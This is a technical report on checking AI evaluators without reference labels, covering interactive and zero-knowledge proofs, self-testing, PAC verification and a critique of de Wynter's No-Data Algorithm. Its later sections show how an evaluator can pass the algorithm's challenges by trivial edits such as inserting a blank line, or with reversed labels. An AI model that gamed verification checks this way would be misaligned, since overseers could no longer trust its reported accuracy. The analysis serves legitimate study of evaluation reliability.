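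The graph protocol is also zero-knowledge. Informally, this means that the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true (Vadhan, 2007, *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge*). It learns nothing else because it could have written the record of the conversation by itself. It guesses which question the coin will pick, renumbers the corresponding graph to get H, and then tosses the coin. If the guess was right, it keeps the attempt, and if not, it tries again. This takes two attempts per round on average and produces a record that is indistinguishable from a real one. Goldreich and colleagues show that a similar procedure works even for a verifier that breaks the rules to try to learn more.

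As a result, a record of passed rounds is not evidence for anyone else. An outsider would have to trust that the verifier chose each question at random after receiving H. The same problem would arise if the company published a log of random challenges that its evaluator had passed.

Goldreich and colleagues also show that if secure encryption exists, every problem in NP has a zero-knowledge proof. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have written proofs that a computer can check quickly. In *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, Blum (1986) explains that such a protocol can leave the verifier almost sure, though never completely, that the prover has a valid proof of a theorem.

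### Testing a program against its own answers

A buggy program that always gives the same output for the same input is easier to question than a dishonest prover, because it cannot adapt its answers to earlier questions. Wikipedia's *Graph isomorphism problem* describes a checker that Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan published in 1995. To check an untrusted program that decides whether two graphs are isomorphic, the checker treats the program as a prover.

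If the program returns "yes", the checker uses the program to build a renumbering. It marks a point in each graph, runs the program to test whether the marked graphs are still isomorphic, and tries other points until the program returns "yes". It continues until it has either a complete renumbering, which it can check, or a contradiction in the program's outputs.

If the program answers "no", the checker picks one of the two graphs by coin toss, randomly renumbers its vertices and has the program test whether the result is isomorphic to the first graph. If the original answer was wrong, the program cannot determine which graph the checker picked, so each such test exposes the error with probability 1/2. This is the same method as in the example with squares, applied to graphs.

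According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, a checker of this kind gives a guarantee only for the input it was run on. The program could still be wrong about other graphs. Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed self-testing, which instead estimates how often a program is right across all its inputs.

Suppose a program is supposed to multiply a number from 0 to 99 by 37 and return the last two digits. The tester picks two random inputs, x and y, and checks that

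P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y)

keeping only the last two digits of every sum. If x = 58 and y = 71, then x + y is 129, which becomes 29. A correct program returns 46 for 58, 27 for 71 and 73 for 29. Since 46 + 27 = 73, it passes. A program that returned 72 for 29 would fail. The tester never has to multiply by 37.

A function that satisfies this equation for all inputs is linear. In *Lecture Notes on Linearity (Group Homomorphism) Testing*, Goldreich (2016) shows that a linear function always passes the test, while a program that differs from every linear function on at least a share δ of inputs fails each test with a probability of at least 0.5δ or 0.1666, whichever is smaller. For δ = 10%, that is 5% per test, so if a program passes 59 tests, which use 177 outputs, we can be 95% confident that it differs from some linear function on less than 10% of inputs. In *Linearity Testing*, Moshkovitz (2016)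 notes that no test could use fewer than three outputs at a time, because some functions that are far from linear still match a linear function on any two inputs.

The tests so far use no correct answers, so they can't establish that the program multiplies by 37. A program that multiplies by 36 also passes every test, as does one that multiplies by 63, which gives the negative of every correct answer. A version of the inversion argument therefore applies to self-testing. But there are only 100 linear functions here, one for each possible value of P(1), so a single known answer, 1 × 37 = 37, identifies the right one.

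The program might be wrong about the input 1, but the tester can work around this by choosing a random r and calculating P(1 + r) − P(r). If the program matches multiplication by some number c on at least 90% of inputs, this difference equals c at least 80% of the time. The tester repeats the calculation with several values of r and takes the most common result. If that is 37, the program is right on at least 90% of its inputs. Warmbrand (2003) explains in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* that the same calculation can correct the program's other answers.

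One correct answer is so informative because the equation is so restrictive. Of the 100¹⁰⁰ ways to assign an output to each of the 100 inputs, only 100 pass every test. The relations a company can use for Frisian text, such as the one about blank lines, are much looser, so one correct label would rule out very few of the labellings that satisfy them.

### Verifying a learned rule with fewer labels

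When nobody can define the correct labels exactly, a verifier has to learn something about them from examples. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) asked whether an untrusted prover could let the verifier use fewer labelled examples. They called their method PAC verification, after a standard theory of machine learning in which a rule should be "probably approximately correct".

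Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, uses a seller and a buyer of AI models to explain the problem. The seller says it has collected good data and trained a good model. The buyer can run the labelled test described earlier and find, for example, that the model is 80% accurate. But that doesn't tell the buyer whether 80% is the best such a model can do or whether the seller did a poor job. A cryptographic proof that the seller ran its training program correctly would not help, because the program could have run correctly on bad data.

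Let L(h) be the share of items that a rule h labels wrongly, and let L* be the lowest such share for any rule in a given class. A rule is good enough if

L(h) ≤ α · L* + ε

where α is at least 1 and ε is a small margin. The verifier ends the exchange by either rejecting or choosing a rule. Completeness means that with an honest prover it chooses a good enough rule with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Soundness means that with any prover, the probability that it chooses a rule that is not good enough is at most δ. In this definition δ is the allowed risk of failure.

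The number of labelled examples needed to estimate L(h) does not depend on the class of rules. If the class is known to contain a perfect rule, L* is zero and the verifier needs only this estimate. Otherwise, the prover must also convince the verifier that L* is not much lower than L(h), meaning that no rule in the class does much better than h.

Suppose a supplier offers a rule for Frisian: flag an answer if more than 10% of its words are missing from a dictionary. Of all answers, 6% are bad ones that the rule accepts and another 6% are good ones that it flags, so its error rate is 12%. A lower cutoff would still flag those good answers, and a higher cutoff would still accept those bad ones, so every cutoff has an error rate of at least 6%. The supplier's rule therefore makes at most twice as many errors as the best cutoff. The company can check both 6% figures with a modest random sample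 of labelled answers.

Verification needs fewer labelled examples than learning when a rule has many cutoffs, such as a separate one for each of d topics. The supplier then sends figures like these for every topic. Learning all the cutoffs takes a number of labelled examples roughly proportional to d. Verifying them to within a factor of two (α = 2) takes a number roughly proportional to √d, because the verifier checks whether the errors as a whole are distributed as the supplier says, without measuring each topic separately. If d rises from 100 to 10,000, the labels needed for learning increase about 100 times, but those for verification only about 10 times. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that the verifier could not achieve this reduction without the prover's help.

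Other classes offer almost no saving. The same paper constructs one for which verification takes about as many labelled examples as learning does.

In another of its protocols, the verifier needs the labels of particular items and can get them only from the prover. It arranges its requests so that it already knows the answers to a random subset, which the prover cannot identify. The company could similarly have a Frisian speaker label some answers, then mix them into a large batch. If an evaluator gave wrong labels to 10% of the batch, 29 of these answers would reveal at least one mistake with 95% probability. They would also reveal mistakes by an honest evaluator that is 90% accurate, so the company would have to decide how many mistakes to allow.

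Later papers reduced the number of labels further. In *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, Gur, Rajgopal and colleagues (2024) studied rules that depend on only k of an item's n yes-or-no features. Their verifier needs a number of labelled examples proportional to 2ᵏ, however large n is. If a label depended on six features, the verifier would need some multiple of 64 examples, whether each item had a hundred features or a million. The result assumes that all combinations of features are equally common and that an honest prover can obtain the true label of any item it chooses. In the Frisian case, somebody would therefore still have to give the prover many correct labels.

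Gur and colleagues also show that if the honest prover has unlimited resources, a fixed number of labelled examples is enough for any class of yes-or-no rules, however complex the class. That number is still not zero, in line with the inversion argument.

*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) connects PAC verification to identity testing. In this problem, a tester must decide whether samples come from a stated distribution or from one that a given family of yes-or-no rules could tell apart from it. Solving it gives a verification protocol that needs few samples, and the converse is partly true. The paper uses this connection to derive new protocols for rules that accept items within several separate intervals or rectangles, and a lower bound on the number of samples that one form of verification needs.

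PAC verification usually deals with a rule that the prover has just learned, but a company often has a finished model without knowing how it was trained. *Refereed Learning* (2025) addresses this case by having the verifier use powerful but untrusted provers to evaluate the opaque model.

### Models that prove their answers

A high average accuracy doesn't show that any particular label is right. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, propose training a model to prove each of its answers. The model receives an input x, gives an answer y, and then responds to a verifier's questions about y. The verifier is an ordinary program written for this task. For any input and any model, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, the soundness error.

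If the verifier has soundness error s and accepts a share β of the model's answers, then at least a share β − s of all the answers are correct. For example, if it accepts 96% and s is 1/8, at least 83.5% are correct. We can raise this lower bound to (β − s)/(1 − s), or 95.4%, because the soundness error applies only to wrong answers. A rejected answer may still be correct, since a model can find the right answer and fail to prove it.

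The company can measure β on unlabelled items, so this method gives a lower limit on accuracy without reference labels. The information about the truth comes from the verifier, which Amit and colleagues call "the anchor of trust". A person has to design it for the task and prove that its soundness error is small.

The experiment in the paper shows what such a verifier needs to know. Amit and colleagues trained a small language model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. The best version convinced the verifier 96% of the time. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, a model can supply the numbers −1 and 3, because

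(−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6

The verifier checks this sum and that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both must also divide the left side of the equation, and therefore 6, so no larger common divisor exists. A wrong answer can never pass, so the soundness error is zero. The verifier doesn't need to know how to find a greatest common divisor, but it must be able to multiply and divide, and its designer must know why these checks are enough.

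One of the two training methods shows the model conversations that the verifier accepted. The other lets the model try to convince the verifier and reinforces its successful attempts. According to Amit and colleagues, developers have since widely adopted a version of the second method under the name "reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards".

Other researchers have used a trained model as the verifier, or had two models argue for opposing answers in front of a human or model judge. These approaches can cover tasks for which nobody can write a checking program. But without a proven limit on how often the verifier accepts wrong answers, β − s is no longer a guaranteed accuracy, and the company needs another reason to trust the verifier.

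An evaluator could prove some of its labels for the Frisian rubric. If it rejects the recipe that sets the oven to 356 °F, it can quote the temperature, and the company can confirm the label without reading Frisian. To prove that an answer is acceptable, the evaluator would have to show that the answer meets all six criteria, including correct grammar. The company would need a program to reliably check proofs about Frisian grammar, and whoever wrote it would need to know the grammar.

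## The No-Data Algorithm: definitions, challenges and procedure

No program reliably checks proofs about Frisian grammar, so the company can't ask its evaluator to prove every label. The No-Data Algorithm only requires the evaluator to produce, for each item, another item that gets the same results under the rubric. A verifier then checks the pair in one of two ways, chosen at random. The more often the evaluator passes, the more the user is supposed to be able to trust its labels.

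*Labelling Data with Unknown References* (de Wynter, June 2025) introduced the No-Data Algorithm. The paper's fourth version, retitled *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (February 2026), defines it as an algorithm that borrows the question-and-answer form of Babai's protocol but does not try to keep anything secret.

### Criteria, rubric and aggregator

De Wynter writes each criterion as a function c: X → {0, 1}. The rubric C applies n criteria in a fixed order and joins the results into a string of n digits, which the aggregator σ turns into a label. If the oven setting of 356 °F is the Frisian recipe's only fault, its string contains one 0 and five 1s.

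The algorithm assumes that f = σC, meaning that the rubric and the aggregator together produce the true label. De Wynter considers this a weak assumption, because an item must have some reason for its label, and if there are several reasons, there must be some way to combine them. A user who does not know the real C or σ can write substitutes. The algorithm then measures trust relative to those substitutes, which may not produce the labelling the user had in mind.

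Some criteria combine simpler conditions. The total rubric, written C̄, lists those conditions separately, alongside the criterion they form. De Wynter's first experiment has an example, in which the items are strings of zeros and ones. The experiment uses two rubrics. The "in-phenomenon" rubric belongs to data that the evaluator knows how to label, and the "out-of-phenomenon" rubric to data that it only claims to know how to label. The in-phenomenon rubric has three criteria:

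- c₀ is 1 if the string has an even number of ones.
- c₁ is 1 if the string starts with a zero or contains 10101, but not both.
- c₂ is 1 if the string has more than five ones.

The aggregator is a majority vote, so the label is 1 if at least two criteria are 1. The total rubric has five entries, because it adds the two halves of c₁: "starts with a zero" and "contains 10101".

The proofs treat every item as a string of zeros and ones. In theory this covers text, since computers store text that way, but de Wynter acknowledges that working with such strings is often not feasible in practice. A criterion like "the grammar is correct" has no simple definition in terms of those digits.

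### One round of questioning

Both parties have the item x and the rubric C. The protocol does not give either of them σ. Since C is public, de Wynter reasons, an evaluator that claims to know f is really claiming to know σ. The questioning about x consists of up to r rounds, each with four steps:

1. The evaluator produces another item, x′, and a label, ỹ′, which is supposed to be the label of x as well.
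2. It commits to both, so it cannot change them during the round.
3. The verifier picks Challenge 1 or Challenge 2, each with probability 1/2.
4. The verifier carries out the check. If the evaluator fails, the questioning about x ends and counts as a failure. If it passes, the next round begins with a new x′.

De Wynter calls this exchange the Evaluator-Verifier (EV) protocol, and calls ỹ′ a "partial" label because the evaluator cannot look up the true label and has to guess it from C(x′).

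Challenge 1 concerns the structure of the two items. The evaluator passes if

∀s ∈ Sₓ, ∃t ∈ Sₓ′ such that ∀c ∈ C̄, c(s) = c(t)

Here Sₓ is a set of relevant parts of x, and Sₓ′ is the corresponding set for x′. In words, every relevant part of x must have a counterpart in x′ that gets the same result on every entry of the total rubric.

Challenge 2 concerns only the results of the ordinary rubric. The evaluator passes if

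C(x′) = C(x)

De Wynter calls the first relation equality up to permutation and the second equality up to isomorphism, and calls two items similar if both relations hold. "Isomorphism" has a looser meaning here than in the graph protocol, since it requires only that the two items get the same rubric results. By definition x′ must also differ from x, although neither formula checks this. De Wynter's shorter account, *The No-Data Algorithm*, numbers the challenges the other way round.

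Similarity depends entirely on the rubric. For the recipe with the Fahrenheit temperature, the evaluator might write a Frisian answer about a hiking route that gives distances in miles. If the new answer has no other fault, both answers fail the criterion about cultural fit and meet the other five, so they pass Challenge 2 despite their different subjects.

The assumption f = σC links Challenge 2 to the label. Any aggregator gives the same label to two items with the same rubric results, so the verifier can confirm that x and x′ share a true label without knowing σ. The proposed label ỹ′ does not appear in either formula, so the result of a check is the same whether ỹ′ is 0 or 1.

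Challenge 2 alone would establish that the true labels match, but de Wynter adds Challenge 1 because the aim is to find out whether the evaluator is lying, which takes more than a matching label. "Lying" here means claiming to be correct without grounds, whether by guessing at random or by being confident without knowledge. It does not require an intention to deceive. *The No-Data Algorithm* describes the rubric as a checklist on which two items can tick the same box for different reasons. If a criterion has the form "this or that", x may meet it through the "this", while the evaluator finds an x′ that meets it by luck through the "that".

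The evaluator knows both challenges beforehand and could prepare an x′ that passes only one of them. But, as in the graph protocol, it has to commit to x′ before the verifier picks one. De Wynter's view is that an evaluator that could pass both would know f.

The verifier has to apply the criteria to x and x′ itself, because nothing else the evaluator sends would show whether they are met. For strings of digits, a short program can count the ones and search for 10101. For Frisian answers, the verifier has to decide whether each one is grammatical and correct, which a language model does in de Wynter's experiment. The link between the outcome and the truth therefore depends on how well the verifier can apply the rubric. A verifier that could apply it reliably to Frisian answers would need only the all-six rule to label them itself.

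### A worked example

Let x be 0111000110. It has five ones, an odd number, so c₀ = 0. It starts with a zero and does not contain 10101, so c₁ = 1. It does not have more than five ones, so c₂ = 0. The rubric therefore gives C(x) = 010, and the majority vote gives the label 0.

The table shows four items that an evaluator might offer as x′. For now, each set of relevant parts contains only the whole string, so Challenge 1 compares x and x′ directly on all five entries of the total rubric. The second column gives the results for c₀, c₁ and c₂, and the next two columns give the halves of c₁.

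| Item | C | Starts with 0? | Contains 10101? | True label | Challenge 1 | Challenge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0111000110 (x) | 010 | Yes | No | 0 | | |
| 0110100110 | 010 | Yes | No | 0 | Pass | Pass |
| 1010100110 | 010 | No | Yes | 0 | Fail | Pass |
| 1110000110 | 000 | No | No | 0 | Fail | Fail |
| 0111000100 | 110 | Yes | No | 1 | Fail | Fail |

The string 0110100110 matches x on every entry, so it passes whichever challenge the verifier picks. The string 1010100110 has the same rubric results as x, but it meets c₁ by containing 10101, whereas x meets it by starting with a zero. An evaluator that offers this string passes the round only if the verifier picks Challenge 2.

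The string 1110000110 fails both challenges, even though it has the same true label as x. An evaluator therefore can't pass just by finding another item with the right label. The string 0111000100 differs from x in only one digit, but that difference makes its number of ones even, so its label is 1.

No string in the table passes Challenge 1 and fails Challenge 2. This is impossible when the criteria apply to whole strings, because the total rubric includes every criterion in C. If a rubric has no compound criteria, C̄ and C are the same list, so the two challenges are the same test.

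The results change if Sₓ contains something else. De Wynter gives no construction for Sₓ, writing only that it depends on the setup, and describes Challenge 1 as looking for a matching substring. Suppose, then, that Sₓ contains every substring of x. No substring of 0111000110 contains 10101 or has more than five ones, so each substring's results depend only on its first digit and on whether its number of ones is odd or even. The substrings 0, 01, 1 and 11 cover all four combinations, and all four candidates in the table contain them. Every candidate would then pass Challenge 1, including the one with a different true label.

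With whole strings, Challenge 1 is at least as strict as Challenge 2. With all substrings, Challenge 1 excludes almost nothing in this example, although some items can pass it and fail Challenge 2. Users of the algorithm have to choose Sₓ first, and the choice determines what a pass means.

### How the evaluator finds a similar item

De Wynter leaves the method to the evaluator. A language model could write a new item, while a program that can only classify could search a pool of existing ones. For example, if the company has a classifier that recognises bad Frisian grammar but cannot write a sentence, it could search the chatbot's other answers for one with the same six results.

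This works only if the pool contains a suitable item. With six yes-or-no criteria there are 2⁶ = 64 possible strings of results, and some combinations of faults may occur only once among the chatbot's answers. A classifier that labelled such an answer correctly would still fail if it had no similar item to offer. De Wynter recognises that an evaluator might give the right label without being able to pass the challenges, but treats this case as out of scope, arguing that a correct guess without an explanation gives no reason for trust, particularly when there are no reference labels.

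### From rounds to a success rate

The No-Data Algorithm runs the EV protocol on every item in the dataset. If the evaluator passes all r rounds for an item, the algorithm keeps the label and records a success. If the evaluator fails any round, the algorithm records a failure and reverses the label with probability φ, the flip probability. At the end, it returns the labels and the record of successes. The success rate is the share of items on which the evaluator passed every round.

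De Wynter describes the label that the protocol returns both as E(x), the evaluator's label for x, and as ỹ′, the label it proposed with x′. These are the same if the evaluator gives x and x′ the same label, as it is supposed to.

Suppose the company runs the algorithm on 1,000 answers with r = 3 and φ = 0.1. If the evaluator passes all three rounds on 860 answers, its success rate is 86%. The algorithm keeps those 860 labels, reverses about 14 of the other 140 and leaves the rest unchanged.

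The success rate depends on the number of rounds. An evaluator with an independent 95% chance of passing each round has an expected success rate of 86% with three rounds and 60% with ten. Two evaluators' success rates are therefore comparable only if the user questioned both for the same number of rounds. De Wynter uses three rounds in the experiments, which gives a claimed probability of missing a lie of (1/4)³, or 1/64.

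The flip probability has no effect on the success rate, because the algorithm reverses a label only after it has recorded the failure. It affects only the final labels. If a share w of the labels that failed the questioning are wrong, reversing them with probability φ changes the expected share of correct ones among them by

φ · (2w − 1)

If 98 of the 140 failed labels are wrong, then w = 0.7. With φ = 0.1, the number of correct labels rises by about 6 on average, and with φ = 1 it rises by 56. If only 42 are wrong, the number of correct labels falls by the same amounts. The best value of φ is 1 when more than half of the failed labels are wrong and 0 when fewer than half are. Intermediate values are a compromise for a user who does not know whether most of them are wrong. De Wynter suggests that users can tune φ afterwards to improve accuracy, but they would need some information about w,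 which the algorithm does not provide.

The algorithm needs at most r rounds per item, so the maximum number of rounds grows in proportion to the dataset's size. De Wynter gives the running time as O(r|D|), where |D| is the number of items, provided that the evaluator and the verifier are reasonably fast. The company would need at most 3,000 rounds for its 1,000 answers. In each round, the evaluator must find a similar item and the verifier must apply the rubric, so the process takes a good deal more work than asking for 1,000 labels. Weak evaluators need fewer rounds because questioning stops at the first failure. An evaluator that passes each round half the time would need an average of 1.75 rounds per item instead of three.

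### More than two labels

The basic algorithm handles only two labels, because reversing a label makes sense only when there are two. For k labels, de Wynter proposes running it k − 1 times, each time comparing one label with all the others. Suppose the company wants to sort answers into "good", "usable" and "bad". The first run would separate "good" from the rest, and the second would separate "usable" from the rest. An answer that belongs to neither group would be labelled "bad".

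Two runs on 1,000 answers take up to 6,000 rounds. They could also produce conflicting labels if the evaluator called the same answer "good" in one run and "usable" in the other. The company could avoid this by limiting the second run to answers that the first had not labelled "good", which would also save some rounds. De Wynter regards the factor of k − 1 as an upper limit and conjectures that more efficient versions exist, but leaves the theory for more than two labels to future work.

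### Allowing near matches

Requiring identical rubric results may be too strict for some uses. De Wynter therefore sketches a variant of Challenge 2 that measures a distance δ between the two strings of results. The evaluator fails if

δ(C(x), C(x′)) ≥ ε

where ε is a threshold between 0 and 1/2. One possible distance is the share of criteria on which the two items differ. With the six Frisian criteria and ε = 0.25, a difference on one criterion gives a distance of 0.17 and passes, while a difference on two gives 0.33 and fails. Setting ε to exactly 0 would make even identical results fail, so a user who wants exact matches has to choose a small positive value.

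This tolerance weakens the link between the check and the label. Suppose x meets all six criteria and x′ meets all except grammar. The pair passes with ε = 0.25, even though x is acceptable and x′ is not. Under a majority vote, a difference on one criterion would often not change the label, so the variant's suitability depends on σ, which the verifier does not have. According to de Wynter, the error bounds stay roughly the same but now depend on how likely the evaluator is to produce an item that is too far away.

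### Why the algorithm needs a rubric

De Wynter calls the need for a well-designed rubric a key limitation and writes that the algorithm "measures what it is told to measure". A high success rate with a bad rubric would create misplaced confidence. De Wynter nevertheless defends the requirement by comparing it to a scientific experiment, in which researchers must interpret the outcomes and combine them before accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In the algorithm, criteria are used to interpret the outcomes and an aggregator combines them. The user is responsible for designing both well.

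The requirement is also not unique to this algorithm. Human annotators usually work from a rubric, and de Wynter cites research showing that their judgements become unreliable when the rubric is poor. Some methods for training language models by reinforcement learning use rubrics as well. However, the No-Data Algorithm depends more on its rubric than an ordinary labelling project does, because its users can't check their results against reference labels to discover that a criterion is misleading.

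The total rubric requires compound criteria to be broken into simpler conditions. This may be impossible with a real rubric, which is one of two shortcomings De Wynter discusses. The proofs depend on this step, but the algorithm can run without it. In the Frisian experiment, only the out-of-phenomenon rubric's criteria could be broken down this way.

A rubric may also be ambiguous. One criterion in the Frisian rubric requires an answer to be correct, while another requires it to follow the user's instructions "even if its answer is wrong". The two are compatible, since a wrong answer can fail the first and meet the second, but an annotator could easily read the second as excusing mistakes. De Wynter did not intend the ambiguity and argues that it did not spoil the experiment, because people and models received the same text. The experiment then tests whether the evaluator labels as a human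 would with the same instructions, including any misreadings they share.

### Why the output is trust

The algorithm returns a full set of labels, but de Wynter treats the success rate as the main result. No choice of φ can recover a labelling that the evaluator does not know, because that would create information out of nothing.

This argument holds for an evaluator that guesses. If half of its failed labels are wrong, then w = 0.5 and the change from flipping is zero for every φ. De Wynter makes the argument about an evaluator whose accuracy is zero, but that example fails with two labels because reversing every label would make them all correct. *The No-Data Algorithm* also gives the guessing version, comparing the result of any amount of flipping to background noise. It adds that flipping improves the labels only slightly even when it helps, and recommends relying on the success rate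 instead.

*The No-Data Algorithm* leaves the scientist to decide what success rate makes an evaluator trustworthy, based on how much noise is tolerable for the task. The company might accept 86% for a chatbot that suggests recipes but reject it for one that answers medical questions. De Wynter also warns users against reading a high success rate as a sign that a language model is infallible.

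## The algorithm's probabilistic guarantee, premise by premise

De Wynter makes two mathematical claims for the No-Data Algorithm. A lemma covers the questioning about a single item. It puts the probability that the verifier misses a lie at (1/4)ʳ after r rounds, which is 1/64, or 1.6%, for three rounds. A theorem then uses this figure to predict the accuracy of the labels that the algorithm returns:

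E[correct] ≤ 1 − (1 − α)(1 − φ + φ(1/4)ʳ)

Here α is the evaluator's own accuracy and φ is the flip probability. The theorem applies to the two-label case and assumes that the evaluator lies about exactly the items it mislabels.

Suppose the company's evaluator is 80% accurate and goes through three rounds. The formula gives an accuracy of 82.0% for φ = 0.1 and 99.7% for φ = 1. It gives 99.2% for φ = 1 even if the evaluator labels by tossing a coin (α = 0.5). If that were right, the company could turn coin tosses into nearly perfect labels without any reference labels. By the inversion argument, this is possible only if one of the theorem's premises contains information about the true labels.

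The paper has made both claims since its first version. The latest version appears to be the fourth, from February 2026. Nobody seems to have published a review or critique of the proofs, so the objections below are this report's own, except where de Wynter anticipates them.

### How the proofs work

To prove the lemma, De Wynter first argues that the two challenges are necessary and sufficient for detecting a lie, because each can catch a difference between x and x′ that the other could miss. An x′ that satisfies both is similar to x, so it has the same true label. De Wynter concludes that an evaluator able to pass both challenges must know f.

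In the proof, a lying evaluator might have a suitable x′ without the right rubric results, or the right rubric results without a suitable x′. Either way it can pass only one of the challenges, and it must commit to x′ before it learns which one the verifier will pick. De Wynter puts its chance of passing a round at 1/4, and therefore of passing r rounds at (1/4)ʳ. *The No-Data Algorithm* repeats the argument informally and adds that this is the worst case.

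The theorem follows from the lemma in a few steps. Take an item that the evaluator has labelled wrongly, and write q for (1/4)ʳ. By assumption the evaluator is lying about this item. With probability q the lie gets through and the label stays wrong. With probability 1 − q the verifier catches it, and the label then stays wrong only if the algorithm does not reverse it. The probability that the label is still wrong at the end is

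q + (1 − q)(1 − φ) = 1 − φ + φq

A share 1 − α of all items starts out mislabelled, so multiplying by 1 − α gives the expected share of wrong labels. Subtracting that from 1 gives the formula.

This calculation puts an upper bound on the errors and therefore a lower bound on the accuracy, so the theorem's "≤" should be "≥". The theorem also requires equal numbers of both labels, which the calculation doesn't need. Both points are easy to correct.

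### The chance of surviving a round

Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the evaluator's x′ would pass Challenge 1 and Challenge 2. The verifier picks each challenge half the time, and its choice does not depend on x′. The evaluator therefore passes a round with probability

(p₁ + p₂) / 2

An evaluator that has prepared for one challenge and has no chance on the other passes with probability 1/2, like a cheating prover in the graph-isomorphism protocol. If it instead has an even chance on the other challenge, it passes with probability 3/4.

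The figure of 1/4 seems to come from multiplying the probability that the verifier picks the unprepared challenge (1/2) by the probability that the evaluator passes it by luck (1/2). That product leaves out the half of the rounds in which the verifier picks the prepared challenge, which the evaluator is certain to pass.

| Evaluator's chances on the two challenges | One round | Three rounds | Rounds needed for an error of 1/64 or less |
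|---|---|---|---|
| Figure in the lemma | 1/4 | 1/64 (1.6%) | 3 |
| Certain on one, none on the other | 1/2 | 1/8 (12.5%) | 6 |
| Certain on one, even on the other | 3/4 | 27/64 (42.2%) | 15 |

If an evaluator lied about all of the company's 1,000 answers, the lemma implies that about 16 of the lies would pass all three rounds. The corrected figures are 125 and 422. One of de Wynter's own simulations supports the correction. It used a decision tree that could match the rubric's results but not necessarily those of the total rubric. On in-phenomenon data, the tree passed all three rounds for 15% to 17% of the items, about ten times the share the lemma allows.

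More rounds would repair this part of the lemma, but it would be simpler for the verifier to run both checks every time. In the graph protocol, it must choose one question because the answers to both would reveal the prover's secret. The No-Data Algorithm has no secret to protect, as de Wynter points out, and both of its checks use only x, x′ and the rubric, which the verifier has as soon as the evaluator commits to x′. Running both checks would reject any x′ that fails either one, even in a single round, whereas choosing one check by coin toss can let through an x′ that fails only the other.

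With this change, a verifier that applies the rubric correctly has zero probability of accepting an x′ that is not similar to x. The remaining question is what we can infer about the evaluator's knowledge from a similar x′.

### Passing without knowing how to label

Suppose the company's evaluator responds to every Frisian answer by inserting a blank line between two paragraphs. The edited answer differs from the original, as the definition of similarity requires, and gets the same result on all six criteria. This method passes both challenges in every round, even though inserting a blank line requires no knowledge of Frisian, the aggregator or any true label.

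The same trick works on strings of digits. The earlier example, 0111000110, has the rubric results 010 and the true label 0. Swapping its last two digits gives 0111000101, which still has five ones, starts with a zero and does not contain 10101. All five entries of the total rubric are unchanged. Some swaps would change a result, but the rubric is public, so a program could try swaps until it found one that changed no results.

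No rule excludes a near copy, though it might seem against the spirit of the exchange. De Wynter's Frisian experiment even prompts the model to act as a paraphraser and write a similar request and answer. Requiring a larger difference would make the task harder but still wouldn't test the aggregator. Someone who understands all six criteria could write a completely new answer with the same results without knowing whether an answer has to meet all six or only four.

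The evaluator's claim to know f amounts to a claim to know the aggregator σ, but neither check depends on σ. Three criteria give eight possible strings of results, and an aggregator assigns one of two labels to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible aggregators. With six criteria there are 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. For any given x and x′, the checks give the same results under every possible aggregator, so passing the challenges cannot help the verifier tell a majority vote from any other aggregator.

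In the first experiment, the component that found an x′ for the decision tree also had access to the rubric but not to σ, and it passed verification every time on in-phenomenon data. This is a counterexample to the claim that passing requires knowledge of σ.

In a proof of knowledge such as the graph protocol, the answers to both questions together reveal a secret that anyone can check. In the labelling protocol, a verifier that runs both checks on the same x′ learns only that two items get the same results, which it worked out for itself. The evaluator's labels might reveal which aggregator it uses, if it uses one consistently. But the verifier has nothing to compare that aggregator with, so it cannot tell whether the evaluator knows σ or has made one up.

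*The No-Data Algorithm* describes the challenges as cryptographically secure. Cryptographers normally use this term when any attacker with realistic computing power has at most a tiny chance of success, but a program that inserts blank lines succeeds against these challenges every time.

### The label is not part of either check

The first half of the proof correctly shows that similar items share a true label. To show that the evaluator knows that label, the proof would also have to connect f(x′) with ỹ′, the label the evaluator commits to. It does not, because ỹ′ does not appear in either challenge.

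This gap gives a counterexample to the lemma. In the appendix, de Wynter defines the error in the lemma as accepting a label other than the true one, and bounds its probability by (1/4)ʳ. Let x be 0111000110, whose true label is 0, and let the evaluator commit to 0111000101 with the label 1. The committed string passes both challenges, whether Challenge 1 compares whole strings or all their substrings. The evaluator can repeat this in every round, so the verifier accepts the wrong label with probability 1 for every r.

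The same gap affects the success rate. If an evaluator reversed all its labels but kept its choices of x′, its accuracy would change from α to 1 − α, but it would pass just as often. A success rate of 86% is therefore equally compatible with an accuracy of 90% and one of 10%. An evaluator that labelled everything "acceptable" could also have a success rate of 86%, or of 100%.

The verifier could check the evaluator's labels for consistency without knowing σ. Items with the same string of results must share a true label, so the verifier could group these items and look for contradictions in their labels. This would soon expose an evaluator that labelled by tossing a coin, but not one that reversed every correct label, because its labels would be consistent.

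The company would need reference labels to rule out the reversed evaluator, but perhaps very few. One correct label for each string of results that occurs in the data would determine σ on those strings, which takes at most eight labels with three criteria and 64 with six. As with the program that multiplies by 37, a few known answers are enough because a strict relation, here f = σC, links them to the rest. This relation is useful only if the verifier can apply C correctly.

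### Whether the challenges are independent

De Wynter needs both challenges because each is supposed to provide information that the other does not. In the proof, De Wynter calls them mutually exclusive in this respect, and *The No-Data Algorithm* describes them similarly. Whether this is right depends on what counts as a relevant part of an item, which the paper never defines.

If the only relevant part is the whole item, an x′ that passes Challenge 1 must also pass Challenge 2, as in the worked example. Then one of the proof's two kinds of lie, a suitable x′ with the wrong rubric results, cannot occur.

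Suppose the relevant parts of a Frisian answer are its sentences. Let x consist of faultless sentences, and let x′ contain the same sentences plus one with a spelling mistake. Then x′ passes Challenge 1, because every sentence in x has a counterpart in x′, but fails Challenge 2, because the added sentence breaks the grammar criterion. Now let x have one sentence with a spelling mistake and another with a factual error, and let x′ have a single sentence with both. Then x′ passes Challenge 2, because the two answers fail the same criteria, but fails Challenge 1, because no sentence in x′ has only a spelling mistake.

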